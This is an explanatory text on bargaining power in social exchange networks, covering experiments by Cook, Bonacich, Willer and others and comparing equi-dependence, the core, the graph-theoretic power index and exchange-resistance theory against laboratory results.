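The direction of the advantage supports the theory better than its size does. On average, the E's got about 25% of the way from an even split to the limit of 20 in their deals with D, and about 43% in their deals with the F's. The small gap between D and F is also a problem for the theory. Bonacich pointed out that Cook and her colleagues had expected D and F to be equally weak, yet the E's consistently earned a little less from D. One plausible reason is that D can approach two E's, while each F can approach only one.

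### Why the central position ends up weak

The two E's are the only people D can get anything from, and they are also by far the best partners for the two F's. D and the F's therefore all want deals with the E's, but each E can make only one deal per period, so at least one of the three must go without a deal with an E.

Suppose everyone begins by offering an even split. In the first period, D trades with the left-hand E, and the right-hand F trades with the right-hand E. The other F has no one left to trade with and earns nothing. In the second period, that F offers the left-hand E 14 points instead of 12. The E accepts, and now D earns nothing. D then offers 15 to either of the E's, which pushes out one of the F's, who comes back with 16. The E's only have to accept the best offer they receive, without threatening anyone or even understanding the network. The offers keep improving because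 each period leaves someone with a reason to bid more.

*Exchange Networks* (Bonacich 2011), an interactive simulation of bargaining in such networks, uses a similar rule. Actors who fail to make a deal in one round offer more in the next, and those who made one offer less. The E's can make a deal in every round, so they offer less and less, while D and the F's take turns being left out and have to raise their offers. The process slows as the F's approach 4 points, since they could get that much from each other. D has no such floor but has to match what the F's are offering.

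D is in a weak position despite having two possible partners, because each of those partners can always turn to an F, while D has no one else to turn to. D never deals with the F's, but if they left, the network would shrink to E–D–E, the two E's would compete for D, and D would have the advantage.

Adding another layer would reverse the advantage again. Suppose a new person, G, joins each end of the line, making it G–F–E–D–E–F–G, with 24 points to divide on every link and no separate deal between the F's. The G's can deal only with the F's, so the F's no longer need to bid for the E's. The E's lose their advantage, and D, whose neighbours are now weak, regains it. The two F's and D can always find a partner, while one of the other four must miss out each time. D has the same two neighbours in all three networks, so nobody could have found the difference by studying only D and the E's.

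Bonacich stated the general principle that in bargaining, it helps to have partners with few options and hurts to have partners with many. Centrality measures usually assume the opposite, that well-connected contacts make a person more important. That assumption works well for communication. In earlier experiments on groups that could pass messages only along certain channels, the person in the most central position typically became the leader. Connections in such networks are positive because people usually have to receive information before they can pass it on, so a contact who hears a great deal is valuable. In bargaining, however, a contact who receives many offers is difficult to deal with. Bonacich therefore proposed a version of centrality in which well-connected partners can lower a position's score.

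### Simulations of larger networks

Cook and her colleagues ran computer simulations of the five-person network and three others, with 7, 10 and 13 people, to test whether the result would hold in larger networks. Each larger network has a single D in the middle linked to three E's, and each E is also linked to one, two or three F's of its own, respectively. As before, deals between F's are worth only 8 points, so the limit for E is still 20. The following table gives the E's average points per deal, as Bonacich reports them, and the share of the other people who cannot get a deal with an E in a given period.

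| People in network | E's | D and F's | Share unable to deal with an E | E's points from D | E's points from F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 33% | 16.96 | 17.94 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 25% | 15.21 | 16.97 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 57% | 18.60 | 19.22 |
| 13 | 3 | 10 | 70% | 19.34 | 20.00 |

The E's came out ahead of D in every network. In the two largest they came close to the limit, and with 13 people they reached it in their deals with the F's. Size alone doesn't always increase the advantage, since the E's did worse in the 7-person network than in the 5-person one. The results follow the share of people who fail to get a deal with an E in a given period, which is one in four with 7 people and seven in ten with 13. Many more people therefore have a reason to improve their offers in the 13-person network.

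Only the experiment shows how real people bargain, since the simulated bargainers follow programmed rules. In the 5-person network, where the two can be compared directly, the simulated E's averaged about 17 points from D and 18 from the F's, compared with about 14 and 15 in the experiment. The E's had the advantage in both, but it was smaller among real people, so the simulated result of 20 points in the 13-person network is not a reliable prediction of what real people would get.

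### Errors in reading a network

The clearest mistake is to treat the most central party as the most powerful without checking the signs of the connections. For example, a cheese maker might buy milk from either of two dairies. Each dairy has one load to sell and could instead sell it to a different village shop that has no other supplier. The cheese maker is in the middle of a map of the local milk trade, but the dairies have the advantage because each has a shop that depends on it, and the cheese maker must match what the shops will pay. If the same map showed who passes on news about milk prices, the central position might well be an advantage. The lines could be identical on both maps, so an analyst has to know what flows along them and whether using one rules out another.

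The number of partners a person has is also an unreliable measure of power. If the 8-point link between the F's is included, all five people in the 1983 experiment had two possible partners, but the E's earned about 40% more than D from the deals between them, and about 80% more than the F's. Everyone in the 1978 experiment had three, so the count could not distinguish between them either. It is more useful to ask what would happen to each partner if the deal fell through. For example, a firm with two customers who cannot buy elsewhere may be in a stronger position than a firm with six customers who can.

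An analyst can also measure power too early. If people who miss out raise their offers a little each time, as in Bonacich's simulation, the Es' advantage grows gradually, and an analyst who watched only the opening periods would underestimate their power. In the balanced network of 1978, early differences in earnings later almost disappeared, so an analyst who stopped too soon could have reported an advantage that did not exist.

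Outside the laboratory, terms may take much longer to settle. A firm that renegotiates wages once a year has only ten bargaining periods in a decade, during which the network may well change several times. An analyst who uses wages or prices as a sign of power should therefore check when the parties last renegotiated them and whether successive agreements are still moving in one direction.

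## Calculating power from a network

Outside options in a network depend on other people's deals, so the analyst has to calculate the terms of all the deals together. Karen Cook and Toshio Yamagishi proposed a way to do this in 1992. They assumed that the two partners in each deal agree on a division that leaves them equally dependent on each other, which Cook and Yamagishi called equi-dependent.

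### Equal gains over the outside options

Suppose that A and B can divide V points, and that A could get O_A elsewhere and B could get O_B. Let x_A and x_B be their shares of the deal. Each party's dependence is its loss on leaving, so equal dependence means that

x_A − O_A = x_B − O_B

Since the shares add up to V, it follows that

x_A = O_A + (V − O_A − O_B) / 2

Swapping A and B in the formula gives B's share. The amount in brackets is the surplus, the total the partners gain by dealing with each other instead of going elsewhere. Each partner receives its outside option plus half the surplus. If V is 24, O_A is 10 and O_B is 4, the surplus is 10, so A gets 15 and B gets 9. If the surplus is negative, the partners have no reason to trade.

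The mathematician John Nash had reached the same division in a different way in 1950. He set out conditions that a reasonable bargain between two people should meet and showed that only the division with the largest product of the two gains meets them. With a surplus of 10, gains of 5 and 5 have a product of 25, while 6 and 4 give 24, and 9 and 1 give 9. Nash's rule therefore produces equal gains whenever an extra point is worth the same to a person however many she already has.

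Nash took the outside options as given, but in a network they come from the other deals. A can approach some other neighbour K, match what K is getting now and keep the rest. If V_AK is the value of a deal between A and K, then

O_A = the largest value of V_AK − x_K among A's other neighbours, or 0 if none is positive

As Azar, Birnbaum and colleagues (2009), in *Convergence of Local Dynamics to Balanced Outcomes in Exchange Networks*, point out, the game theorist Sharon Rochford and the sociologists Cook and Yamagishi arrived at this idea independently. Computer scientists usually call the result a balanced outcome. A reader can find one as follows, if each person can complete one deal:

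1. Find the set of deals with the greatest total value.
2. Start with an even split of each of these deals, and give 0 to anyone who has no deal.
3. Take one pair, hold everyone else's shares fixed, and work out the pair's outside options.
4. Divide that pair's deal by the formula.
5. Move to the next pair, and keep going round until the shares stop changing.
6. Check that no two people who are not trading with each other could both gain by doing so.

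### Three networks

Suppose every link is worth 24 points and each person can complete one deal. In the three-person line A–B–C, only one deal is possible. If A and B make it, C gets 0, so B could offer C next to nothing and keep almost 24. B's outside option is therefore 24. A has no other neighbour, so A's outside option is 0. The surplus is 24 − 24 − 0 = 0, and the formula gives B all 24 points and A none. B would also get all 24 points by trading with C.

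B's advantage depends on what the second link is worth. *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks*, by Bayati, Borgs and colleagues, gives an example in which one of the centre's two possible deals is worth half as much as the other. If B can divide 24 points with A, it can divide only 12 with C. B's outside option is then 12, which leaves a surplus of 12, so B gets 18 and A gets 6.

In the four-person line A–B–C–D, the greatest total is 48, from deals between A and B and between C and D. The two halves of the line are alike, so let each inner person get x and each outer person 24 − x. B could leave A for C, but C already gets x, so B would keep only 24 − x. B's gain over this alternative is x − (24 − x), or 2x − 24. A has no alternative, so A's gain is 24 − x. Setting the gains equal gives 3x = 48, so each inner person gets 16 and each outer person gets 8. Phillip Bonacich's interactive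 demonstration *The Power-Dependence Solution to Five Exchange Networks* (2011) checks this result by comparing losses. If B left A for C, B would have to offer C 16 and would keep 8, so B and A would each lose 8.

The step-by-step procedure gives the same result. From an even split, B's outside option is 12, so B's share rises to 18. Matching B's 18 would leave C only 6 points, so C's share rises only to 15. B's next share is 16.5, C's is 15.75, and B's after that is 16.125. The distance from 16 halves at each step. The shares never reach exactly 16, but a reader can stop once the changes are too small to matter.

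The stem is a triangle, B–C–D, with A attached to B. The greatest total is again 48, from A–B and C–D. C and D are in identical positions, since B is the only other partner for each, so they split their 24 points evenly. B can offer either of them 12 and keep 12, while A's outside option is 0. This leaves a surplus of 12 in A–B, which A and B split evenly, so B gets 18 and A gets 6.

| Person | Four-person line | Stem |
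|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 |
| B | 16 | 18 |
| C | 16 | 12 |
| D | 8 | 12 |

The two networks differ only in that the stem has a link between B and D. In both networks, A trades with B and C with D, so the extra link goes unused and would not appear in a record of completed deals, yet it changes what all four people get. D gains 4 points because D could now trade with B instead of C. C loses the same 4 points, so B could attract C with a smaller offer. As a result, A loses 2 points even though A's own links are the same.

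### Stable outcomes and the core

An outcome is stable if no two people who aren't already trading with each other could both do better by doing so. In symbols, x_A + x_B must be at least V for every unused link between A and B. Stability is a weaker condition than equi-dependence. Any split between two people with no other partners is stable, but only the even split is equi-dependent.

In game theory, the core is the set of outcomes that no group can improve on. When each person can make one deal, the core consists of the stable outcomes. In 1992, Elisa Bienenstock and Bonacich proposed using the core to predict outcomes in exchange networks. The prediction assumes only that people do not pass up a deal that would leave both partners better off, so it requires no theory of how they share a surplus.

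In the three-person line, the core contains only the outcome in which B takes 24, because if B took less, B and the person who gets nothing could make a deal that is better for both. In the four-person line, the core contains every outcome in which B and C together get at least 24. Slides from a University of Toronto course compare three of these, in which the inner people get a half, two-thirds or three-quarters of each deal. A and B gain equally from their deal only at two-thirds. At a half, or 12 points, B gains nothing by staying with A, while A gains 12. At three-quarters, or 18 points, B's outside option is 6, so B gains 12 and A gains only 6.

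The core of the four-person line even includes an outcome in which A and C get 24 points each and B and D get nothing. B can't attract C with a better offer, because C already has all the points that a deal between them would provide. The core therefore doesn't show that the inner positions are stronger. It is more informative about the stem, where B must get at least as much as either C or D. Since C and D divide 24 points, one of them gets at least 12, so B gets between 12 and 24.

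These calculations treat bargaining as a single round, but most experiments repeat it. Whitmeyer (1997), in *Applying General Equilibrium Analysis & Game Theory to Exchange Networks*, argued that repetition enlarges the core of the three-person line. If A and C took turns sitting out, B would face one partner at a time and any division would be possible, so A and C could each average up to 12 points a round. Whitmeyer concluded that the shape of an isolated network only partly determines power, and that strategy determines the rest. The arrangement works only if whoever is sitting out doesn't undercut the other to earn something that round. Whitmeyer answered that undercutting restarts the competition that ruins them both. This gives A and C a good reason to keep taking turns if both expect to go on bargaining for a long time, but not in the last round.

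Whitmeyer also explained why large markets leave less room for strategy. If one person wants to sell widgets and another wants to buy them, any price between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum is in the core. As identical sellers and buyers join them, the range narrows until a single price remains, which everyone has to accept.

### Networks with no stable outcome

Some networks have no stable outcome. The simplest is a triangle with three equal links, where only two of the three people can trade, and they share 24 points while the third gets 0. At least one of the traders has 12 or less, so the third person can offer that trader 13 and keep 11. Whoever is left out of the new deal can then make the next offer. No division of the points prevents this, because stability requires each pair to have at least 24 points between them. Adding the three conditions counts each person twice,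 so the three people would need at least 36 points in total, but they have only 24.

The same arithmetic gives a general test for whether a stable outcome exists. The test allows people to complete fractions of deals, as long as each person's fractions add up to no more than one. In the triangle, everyone could make half a deal with each neighbour, for a total of three half-deals worth 36 points together. A stable outcome exists only if fractional deals cannot produce a higher total than whole deals.

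The five-person network that Cook and her colleagues used in 1983 fails this test. Its four 24-point links and the 8-point link between the two F's form a ring. Whole deals produce at most 48 points, but half a deal on every link would produce 52. The 20-point limit for the E's was based on what an F could get elsewhere, but it is not a stable outcome. If the E's took 20, one F would have 4 points and the other nothing. The F with nothing could then offer the other F 5 of the 8 points on their link and keep 3. Without that link, the outcome in which the E's take all 24 points is stable. With it, the network still favours the E's, but equi-dependence gives no exact figure for their advantage.

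When all links are worth the same, an analyst can use a quick rule to find the positions that take everything and those that get nothing. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare apply the rule to networks of buyers and sellers. A position is under-demanded, and gets nothing, if the greatest possible number of deals can go ahead without it. Its neighbours are over-demanded and take everything. In the three-person line, either end can miss out, so the centre takes all 24 points. In the four-person line, nobody has to miss out, so the rule doesn't settle the division and the analyst needs the equi-dependence formula. The rule fails in a triangle, which cannot be a network of buyers and sellers, because each person would be both under-demanded and over-demanded and would have to get both 0 and 24.

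### Larger networks

Checking every possible set of deals by hand soon becomes impractical. In 2008 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos published an algorithm that finds the balanced outcomes in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. It solves a series of optimization problems, each maximizing the smallest remaining margin. Kleinberg and Tardos also proved that a network has a balanced outcome exactly when it has a stable one, so the test with fractional deals checks for both. Bayati and colleagues note that earlier work in economics, written in the more general language of cooperative games, already implied these results.

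People bargaining in a network do not see all of it, so they may be unable to find a balanced outcome even when a fast algorithm can. Azar and colleagues therefore studied rebalancing one deal at a time, which uses only local information. They proved that this procedure always converges, and that it converges to a balanced outcome whenever one exists for the chosen set of deals. However, their upper bound on the time it takes grows exponentially with the size of the network. The procedure also fixes who deals with whom before anyone bargains over terms. Bayati and colleagues objected that people already committed to a partner have lost their bargaining power. In their model, people exchange offers with all their neighbours before pairing off, and the offers approach a balanced outcome in a time that hardly depends on the size of the network. They extended the model to people who can make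 several deals, such as an employer with several vacancies.

The order of the steps can matter too. Suppose four people stand in a square, A–B–C–D–A, where A trades with B and C trades with D. If A starts with 20 points and C with 4, and both pairs recalculate at the same moment, A and C keep swapping shares forever. If the pairs take turns, A drops to 4 at the first step, C is already at 4, and nothing changes after that.

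That result is balanced, but so is every other outcome in which A and C get the same share and B and D get the rest. Suppose A gets 4 points. A's only alternative is to offer D slightly more than 20, which would leave A with at most 4, and B's only alternative is worth 20. The surplus is 0, so the formula doesn't change the shares. Equi-dependence even permits A and C to take everything, although the four positions are identical. An analyst who finds a balanced outcome should therefore check for others before reporting it as the prediction. The stem and the three- and four-person lines each have only one balanced outcome.

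### What the network would lose

Cook and her colleagues had suggested a simpler measure in 1983. A position's vulnerability score is the amount by which the network's greatest possible point total falls when that position is removed. In their five-person network, the total is 48 points. Removing D or one F leaves it at 48, but removing one E lowers it to 32. Each E therefore scores 16 and everyone else scores 0, which correctly identifies the E's as the powerful positions.

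David Willer, who was developing a rival theory, objected in 1986 that the method leads to contradictions. The four-person line shows how it can conflict with the theory behind it. Removing an outer person leaves a three-person line worth 24 points, and removing an inner person leaves one pair, also worth 24. The total falls by 24 either way, so all four positions get the same score, even though B has C as an alternative partner and A has no alternative. Everyone in the stem also gets the same score. This happens in every network with equal links in which everyone can trade at once, because removing anybody leaves one person without a partner and reduces the total by exactly one deal.

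Cook, Gillmore and Yamagishi replied in the same journal with an article about removing links as well as positions. But removing the link between B and C from the four-person line also leaves the total at 48, so that link scores 0 even though it gives B and C their whole advantage. Without it, the line becomes two separate pairs whose members have equal power. The total is a flawed measure because a person can gain from an alternative that adds nothing to it.

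### Counting paths

Barry Markovsky, Willer and Travis Patton published the graph-theoretic power index in 1988. It requires only a map of the links. The catalogue *Zoo of Centralities* defines it as the number of advantageous paths from a position minus the number of disadvantageous ones:

GPI = m1 − m2 + m3 − m4 + …

Here m1 is the number of one-step paths from the position, m2 the number of two-step paths, and so on. Paths of the same length count separately only if they share nothing but their starting point. A one-step path leads to a possible partner, which is an advantage. A two-step path leads to a competitor for that partner, which is a disadvantage. A three-step path gives the competitor another option, which reduces the competition.

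| Position | Steps: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | GPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-person line, centre | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Three-person line, end | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four-person line, inner | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Four-person line, outer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Five-person line, middle | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five-person line, beside the middle | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Five-person line, end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

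In the five-person line, the people next to the middle person have the most power by the index, as the E's did in 1983. In the four-person line, everyone scores 1, so the index shows no difference between inner and outer positions.

A second step uses the scores to predict who will trade. Each person seeks the neighbours with lower scores or, if there are none, the weakest neighbours. A link remains only if both people seek each other. If the network breaks into pieces, the analyst scores each piece again. In the stem, A scores 1 and the others score 2. B seeks only A, so the links from B to C and D are removed, leaving two pairs in which everyone scores 1. By this index too, nobody in the stem has a large advantage.

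Noah Friedkin found a five-person network in which this procedure never ends. B and D are linked to each other and to two other people, both called C, and A is linked only to B. As Lovaglia, Skvoretz and colleagues (1996) explain in *Automated Theoretical Analysis of Exchange Networks*, B scores 4 and D scores 3, so the C's seek D and avoid B. The network then splits into a pair, A–B, and a line, C–D–C. B now scores lower than D, so the C's go back to B and the calculation repeats.

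Lovaglia and colleagues changed the rule so that someone whose neighbours are all stronger seeks all of them. They reasoned that a person who will lose nearly everything has little reason to care which partner has the higher score. The C's then seek both B and D, and the network stays whole. This fixed Friedkin's example, but other networks caused similar problems, and the general procedure needed seven rules. Friedkin's network is easy to solve with equi-dependence, because B and D can make only two deals while A and the C's need three, so B and D take all 24 points from each deal.

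### Strong and weak power

Markovsky and his co-workers eventually distinguished three kinds of network. In a strong-power network, such as the three-person line, the favoured people can always make a deal, while the others can deal only with them and at least one is left without a deal. In an equal-power network, such as a triangle or a square, everyone has the same chance of making a deal. *Improving the Precision and Parsimony of Network Exchange Theory* (Emanuelson, 2005) defines weak-power networks as all the rest, including the four-person line and the stem.

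Competition keeps driving offers up only in strong-power networks. In the three-person line, every deal leaves someone out, and that person then has a reason to offer more. In the four-person line, an outer person is left out only if the two inner people trade with each other. If the inner people trade with their outer partners instead, everyone has a deal and nobody has to raise an offer.

To measure weak power, researchers calculate each person's chance of making a deal, assuming that people choose among their neighbours at random. In the four-person line, B and C each choose the other half the time, so there is a one in four chance that they choose each other and trade, leaving the outer people without a deal. Otherwise, one inner person trades with an outer neighbour, and the remaining two trade with each other. Inner people are therefore certain of a deal, and outer people have a 75%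 chance.

The same method works for the stem. On each try, there is a 1/2 chance that A will end up with a deal, a 1/3 chance that B will trade with C or D and leave A out, and a 1/6 chance that no two people will choose each other, in which case they try again. A's overall chance of a deal is therefore 60%, while B is certain of one.

These chances alone do not show whether a network has strong or weak power. Lovaglia and colleagues calculated that the end people in the five-person line, which has strong power, have a 69% chance, only slightly below the 75% in the four-person line, which has weak power. They therefore used the index to check for strong power before using the chances. They also devised a method that identifies strong power by calculating the chances repeatedly, and its results matched those of the revised index in every network they checked.

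### Exchange-resistance

The theory behind the index, which Willer and his colleagues call elementary theory, divides each deal by equal resistance. Heckathorn used a similar idea to avoid comparing utilities between people. If P is what a person gets, P_max the best she can hope for and P_con what she gets without an agreement, then

R = (P_max − P) / (P − P_con)

A person's resistance to an offer is high when the offer is far below the best she can hope for and barely above what she would get without a deal. *An Elementary Theory of Social Structure* (Emanuelson, 2013) gives the example of a seller with a DVD that is worth at most $36 to a buyer. Prices are in whole dollars, so each side can hope to gain at most $35, and each gets nothing if they do not agree. Their resistances are equal at a price of $18.

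A second buyer changes the seller's P_con. If the rival has offered $18, equal resistance with the first buyer gives a price of about $24. If the rival matches that price, it rises to about $27, and so on until the buyer keeps only the last dollar. When one side has to compete, equal resistance thus leads to nearly the same extreme result as equi-dependence.

The same equation can handle a case that most network calculations leave out, in which someone needs several deals at once. Emanuelson's example is a film director who must hire all three actors for a film. Suppose that each contract divides 24 points and that the first splits evenly. If the second negotiation fails, the director loses the 12 points already gained, so P_con is −12, and equal resistance gives the director 9.6 points and the second actor 14.4. By the third contract, the director has 21.6 points to lose and gets only about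 8.3. Equal gains would give the director only 6 points in the second negotiation, so the two rules do not always give the same result.

In the simplest version that Emanuelson tested for weak-power networks, P_con is half the deal's value times the person's chance of being included, and P_max is P_con plus half the deal's value. In the four-person line, P_con is 12 for an inner person and 9 for an outer one, and equal resistance gives them 13.5 and 10.5. Other versions, which square the chances or allow for each person's number of links, give inner people about 14.5.

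The equation hides a close relation to Cook and Yamagishi's formula. Because P_max is always half the value of the deal above P_con, the two resistances are equal exactly when both people gain the same amount over P_con. The formula for equi-dependence therefore gives the same answer with P_con in place of the outside option:

(24 + 12 − 9) / 2 = 13.5

The two methods disagree about the four-person line only because they start from different fallbacks. Under equi-dependence, B's fallback is the 8 points B could get by offering C as much as C gets now, and A has no fallback. The resistance calculation gives A a fallback of 9 points because A usually finds a deal. That is high if A's only possible partner has just walked away, but it may be closer to what people expect when they begin to bargain.

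### Expected value

Friedkin also developed his own model in the early 1990s, which treats power as a person's expected earnings. It starts from the sets of deals that could take place, gives each set a probability, and uses those probabilities to average each person's earnings. Each partner's share of a deal depends on how dependent the two are on each other.

Averages of this kind can differ considerably from the terms of a deal. Suppose that an outer person in the four-person line gets 10.5 points from each deal but makes one only 75% of the time. The outer person then averages about 7.9 points a round. An inner person gets 13.5 points in those rounds and 12 in the rest, if the two inner people split evenly when they trade with each other, for an average of about 13.1. The gap is 3 points within a deal but just over 5 points on average, because the outer person is sometimes left out. Similarly,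 for a casual worker who is idle one week in four, average earnings are a better guide to living standards than the weekly wage.

### Which calculation to use

The table below gives the methods' predictions for the most favoured person's share of a 24-point deal. Nobody is favoured in the triangle, so there the table gives the share of either person who trades.

| Method | Three-person line | Four-person line | Stem | Triangle |
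|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equi-dependence | 24 | 16 | 18 | no answer |
| Core, single round | 24 | 0 to 24 | 12 to 24 | no answer |
| Power index | nearly all | no strong advantage | no strong advantage | no advantage |
| Resistance with chances of inclusion | outside its scope | 13.5 | 14.4 | outside its scope |

The power index or the test for over-demanded positions is enough to determine only whether someone could take nearly everything, and neither requires information about how people bargain. But both assume that all links are equally valuable. Suppose that in the four-person line the outer links are still worth 24 points but the middle one is worth less. Equi-dependence gives B and C no advantage until the middle link is worth more than 12 points, because below that neither could offer the other the 12 points they already get from an even split. The path count doesn't change with the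 value of the link.

Equi-dependence is therefore the better choice when deals differ in value, as jobs and contracts usually do, or when the question is how much a new alternative would change the terms. It assumes that people know roughly what their alternative partners are getting and that a point matters equally to both partners. When people change partners often, the resistance calculation accounts for the risk of being left out by chance, which equi-dependence ignores. However, it assumes that people choose partners at random, which poorly describes a firm with a long-standing supplier. Friedkin's approach is more suitable if average earnings matter more than the terms of a single deal.

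The core is useful when the analyst wants to avoid assumptions about how people share a surplus. It can rule out a claim, such as that B must accept less than 12 points in the stem, even when it can't give an exact figure. For the four-person line, the analyst has to choose between 13.5 and 16 on other grounds, most directly by observing what people in that position get.

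## How well the calculations predict behaviour

Across eight pooled laboratory sessions, Emanuelson found that people in the inner positions of the four-person line averaged about 13.6 of the 24 points when they traded with an outer partner. This is close to the 13.5 points that the resistance calculation predicts and well below the 16 that equi-dependence predicts. In the stem, the favoured person averaged 14.4 points. The resistance calculation also gives 14.4, while equi-dependence gives 18.

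The participants were undergraduate volunteers who earned money according to their points. They bargained by computer from separate rooms, and their screens showed the whole network and everyone's earnings. Every few rounds they changed positions, until each person had occupied all of them, so a stubborn bargainer could not make one position look stronger than it was.

### Predicted and observed shares

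Borch and Girard's *Predicting Patterns of Exchange in Economic Exchange Networks* reports results for other lines in which each person could also make only one deal. In all of these lines, equi-dependence favours the person next to the end. The table compares its predictions with what favoured people actually got. The averages for the four-person line and the stem are Emanuelson's, and the rest are Borch and Girard's. For the longer lines, the table uses their separate figures for the first deal of each round.

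| Network | Equi-dependence | Observed average |
|---|---|---|
| Three-person line | 24 | about 23 |
| Five-person line | 24 | 17.5 |
| Stem | 18 | 14.4 |
| Six-person line | 18 | 12.4 |
| Four-person line | 16 | 13.6 |

Equi-dependence correctly predicts who gets more than half in every row, but it gets the size of the advantage roughly right only in the three-person line. In the four-person line, the stem and the five-person line, favoured people obtained between 40% and 46% of their predicted gain over an even split. In the six-person line they obtained 7%, though from a small sample.

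The five-person line shows one reason for the shortfall. People close their deals one after another, and each deal changes the network for those who remain. When an end person and their neighbour traded first, the other three formed a three-person line, whose centre averaged 18.8 points. When the middle person traded first, one of the favoured people was left alone with an end partner. The two now depended equally on each other, and the favoured person averaged only 13.9 points, significantly less than in first deals.

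Someone who might lose an advantage halfway through a round has a reason to settle early for less. In 2008 Buskens and Van de Rijt built this incentive into a sequential version of power-dependence theory, which predicts more equal splits than the original. Neuhofer and colleagues reported that it predicted outcomes better than equi-dependence but worse than the resistance calculation.

### The first comparative tests

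In 1993 Skvoretz and Willer became the first to test several of these theories against one another in experiments. They compared the core, equi-dependence, Friedkin's expected value model and their own exchange-resistance theory on six small networks, and found that exchange-resistance fitted the results best.

Two years later, Lovaglia, Skvoretz and colleagues (1995), in *Negotiated exchanges in social networks*, extended the resistance approach to give exact predictions of people's profits. They compared the same theories with two new versions of their own. Both versions used people's chances of making a deal, and the more accurate one, which also outperformed the other theories, gave an advantage to anyone with more links than their partner. They reasoned that people who can't work out what their place in a network implies may judge their strength by something simpler, such as how many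 partners they have.

A larger test did not support this result. Emanuelson compared both versions, and a third that squares the chances, on eight networks instead of the four in earlier work. If the number of links mattered, favoured people with more links should have earned more than favoured people with fewer, but they earned significantly more in only one of three comparisons. The effect should also have been strongest early on, before people learned how often they would miss out, but Emanuelson found no significant early peak in any of the eight networks. The plain version's predictions differed from the observed averages by about 0.5 points, compared with 1.1 for the version that gives people an advantage for having more links.

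The resistance approach did well in all these tests, but the version that did best changed when Emanuelson added data. A one-point difference between two models means little if they were tested on only three or four networks.

### Ten theories on the same data

In 2008 Willer and Emanuelson tested ten theories on the largest data set then available, from 53 sessions on seven small weak-power networks. The ten included the theories already mentioned, a bargaining model by Braun and Gautschi, a computer simulation of bargaining, and Burke's identity theory, in which people mainly try to avoid being left out.

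Each theory received two scores. The deviation score is the average gap, in points, between the predicted and observed shares, with more weight on deals that should happen more often. The other score is the number of predictions that did not differ significantly from the observed average. This count can overstate a theory's accuracy when results vary a lot from session to session. In one six-person network in Emanuelson's earlier study, for example, the observed average was 14.0 points, and predictions of 13.5, 14.5 and 14.6 all counted as correct.

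Elementary theory, using the plain resistance calculation, came first. Willer and Emanuelson's new model, which combined expected value with resistance, came second. Power-dependence theory, in Cook and Yamagishi's equi-dependence version, came ninth.

Willer and Emanuelson also considered a suggestion that predicting 12 points each, regardless of the network, would beat all ten theories. This rule would have placed just below the middle, ahead of power-dependence theory, with a deviation score of 1.28 and two supported predictions. The best theory had less than a quarter of that deviation score and more than four times as many supported predictions.

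This is a serious failure for a theory that offers exact shares, but it is easy to explain. In Emanuelson's earlier results for the same seven networks, favoured people averaged about 13.4 points, so predicting an even split of 12 could never be far wrong. Equi-dependence overshoots, and its figure of 16 for the four-person line is 2.4 points too high, whereas an even split is 1.6 points too low.

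Predicting an even split, however, does not show who has the advantage or in which network it is greatest. Willer and Emanuelson acknowledged that power-dependence theory ranks many of these differences correctly. It ranks the favoured position in the stem highest, followed by the one in the four-person line and the one in a square with a single diagonal link. The observed averages followed the same order, at 14.4, 13.6 and 12.8. A union that wants to know which of two employers has more power over its members would learn more from this ranking than from a rule that is closer on average but gives the same answer for both.

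Consistency was another of their criteria. They found that power-dependence theory gave some inconsistent predictions, and a faulty computer program could not be the cause because these predictions appear in Cook and Yamagishi's 1992 article. They also showed that a calculation of people's chances of making a deal can give contradictory results. The simplest case is a line of five people, where starting the calculation from one of the two people beside the middle gives different results from starting with the other, although their positions are identical. Checking that mirror-image positions receive the same score is a quick way to catch such errors.

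### Researchers testing their own theories

Willer was a founder of elementary theory, so he and Emanuelson were comparing theories that included his own. The tests in 1993 and 1995 also included the testers' own theory, which performed best each time. Other theorists have reported similar success. Braun and Gautschi, for example, used Skvoretz and Willer's data and concluded that their own model did at least as well as the best published theories.

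This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers naturally refine a theory on the kinds of network they study and then test it on similar ones. Lovaglia and colleagues had already used results from the four-person line and the stem to choose between versions of the resistance calculation, and both networks were in the 2008 test. In addition, the program that produced the power-dependence predictions came from Skvoretz, who had helped develop the rival theory.

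The best reason to accept the ranking is that Buskens and Van de Rijt found that, on the 2008 data, the resistance calculation outperformed the competing theory they were promoting. Readers can also check the low position of equi-dependence without relying on anyone's scoring, by working out the values 16 and 18 by hand and comparing them with the averages.

### Bargaining among 36 people

Most of these networks had six people or fewer. In *A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks*, Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues (2010) ran 54 games with 36 people in each. Every link was worth $2, and each game lasted 60 seconds. Players could see the offers made to them, how many partners each of their own partners had, and the best offers those partners were receiving, but not the rest of the network.

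The players closed 1,271 deals and split 423 of them, or a third, exactly evenly. The average split was about 60 to 40. Extreme splits were rare even where equi-dependence predicts them. In the networks where each person could make one deal and a few people had many partners, anyone with two or more partners who had no one else to deal with should have taken nearly everything. At least 30 deals should therefore have given one side 98% or more, but only six did, and only ten gave one side more than 90%.

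Equi-dependence also assumes that people find the set of deals with the greatest total value. On average, the players closed about 92% of the possible deals. More than half of the money they missed out on was lost because two people who could still have traded with each other did not agree on a split.

The direction of the results was much closer to what the theory implies. In the networks with one deal per person, people with more partners got larger shares (a correlation of 0.59), and people whose partners had many partners got smaller ones (−0.60). Counting a person's partners therefore helped predict their share in these networks, but how many partners those partners had mattered just as much.

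One network tested whether connections that players cannot see affect their share of a deal. It contained two sets of three people who each had six partners, and each of those partners had seven. The sets differed only in who those partners could trade with instead. In the first set, the partners could turn to people who had no one else to trade with, while in the second they could turn only to people with many partners. The first set averaged 35% of a deal and the second 57%. The players could not have seen the reason on their screens, but it affected the offers they received. Equi-dependence has no stable prediction for this network, but its reasoning correctly implies that the first set would get less, because partners are hard to bargain with when they can turn to people who have no one else to trade with.

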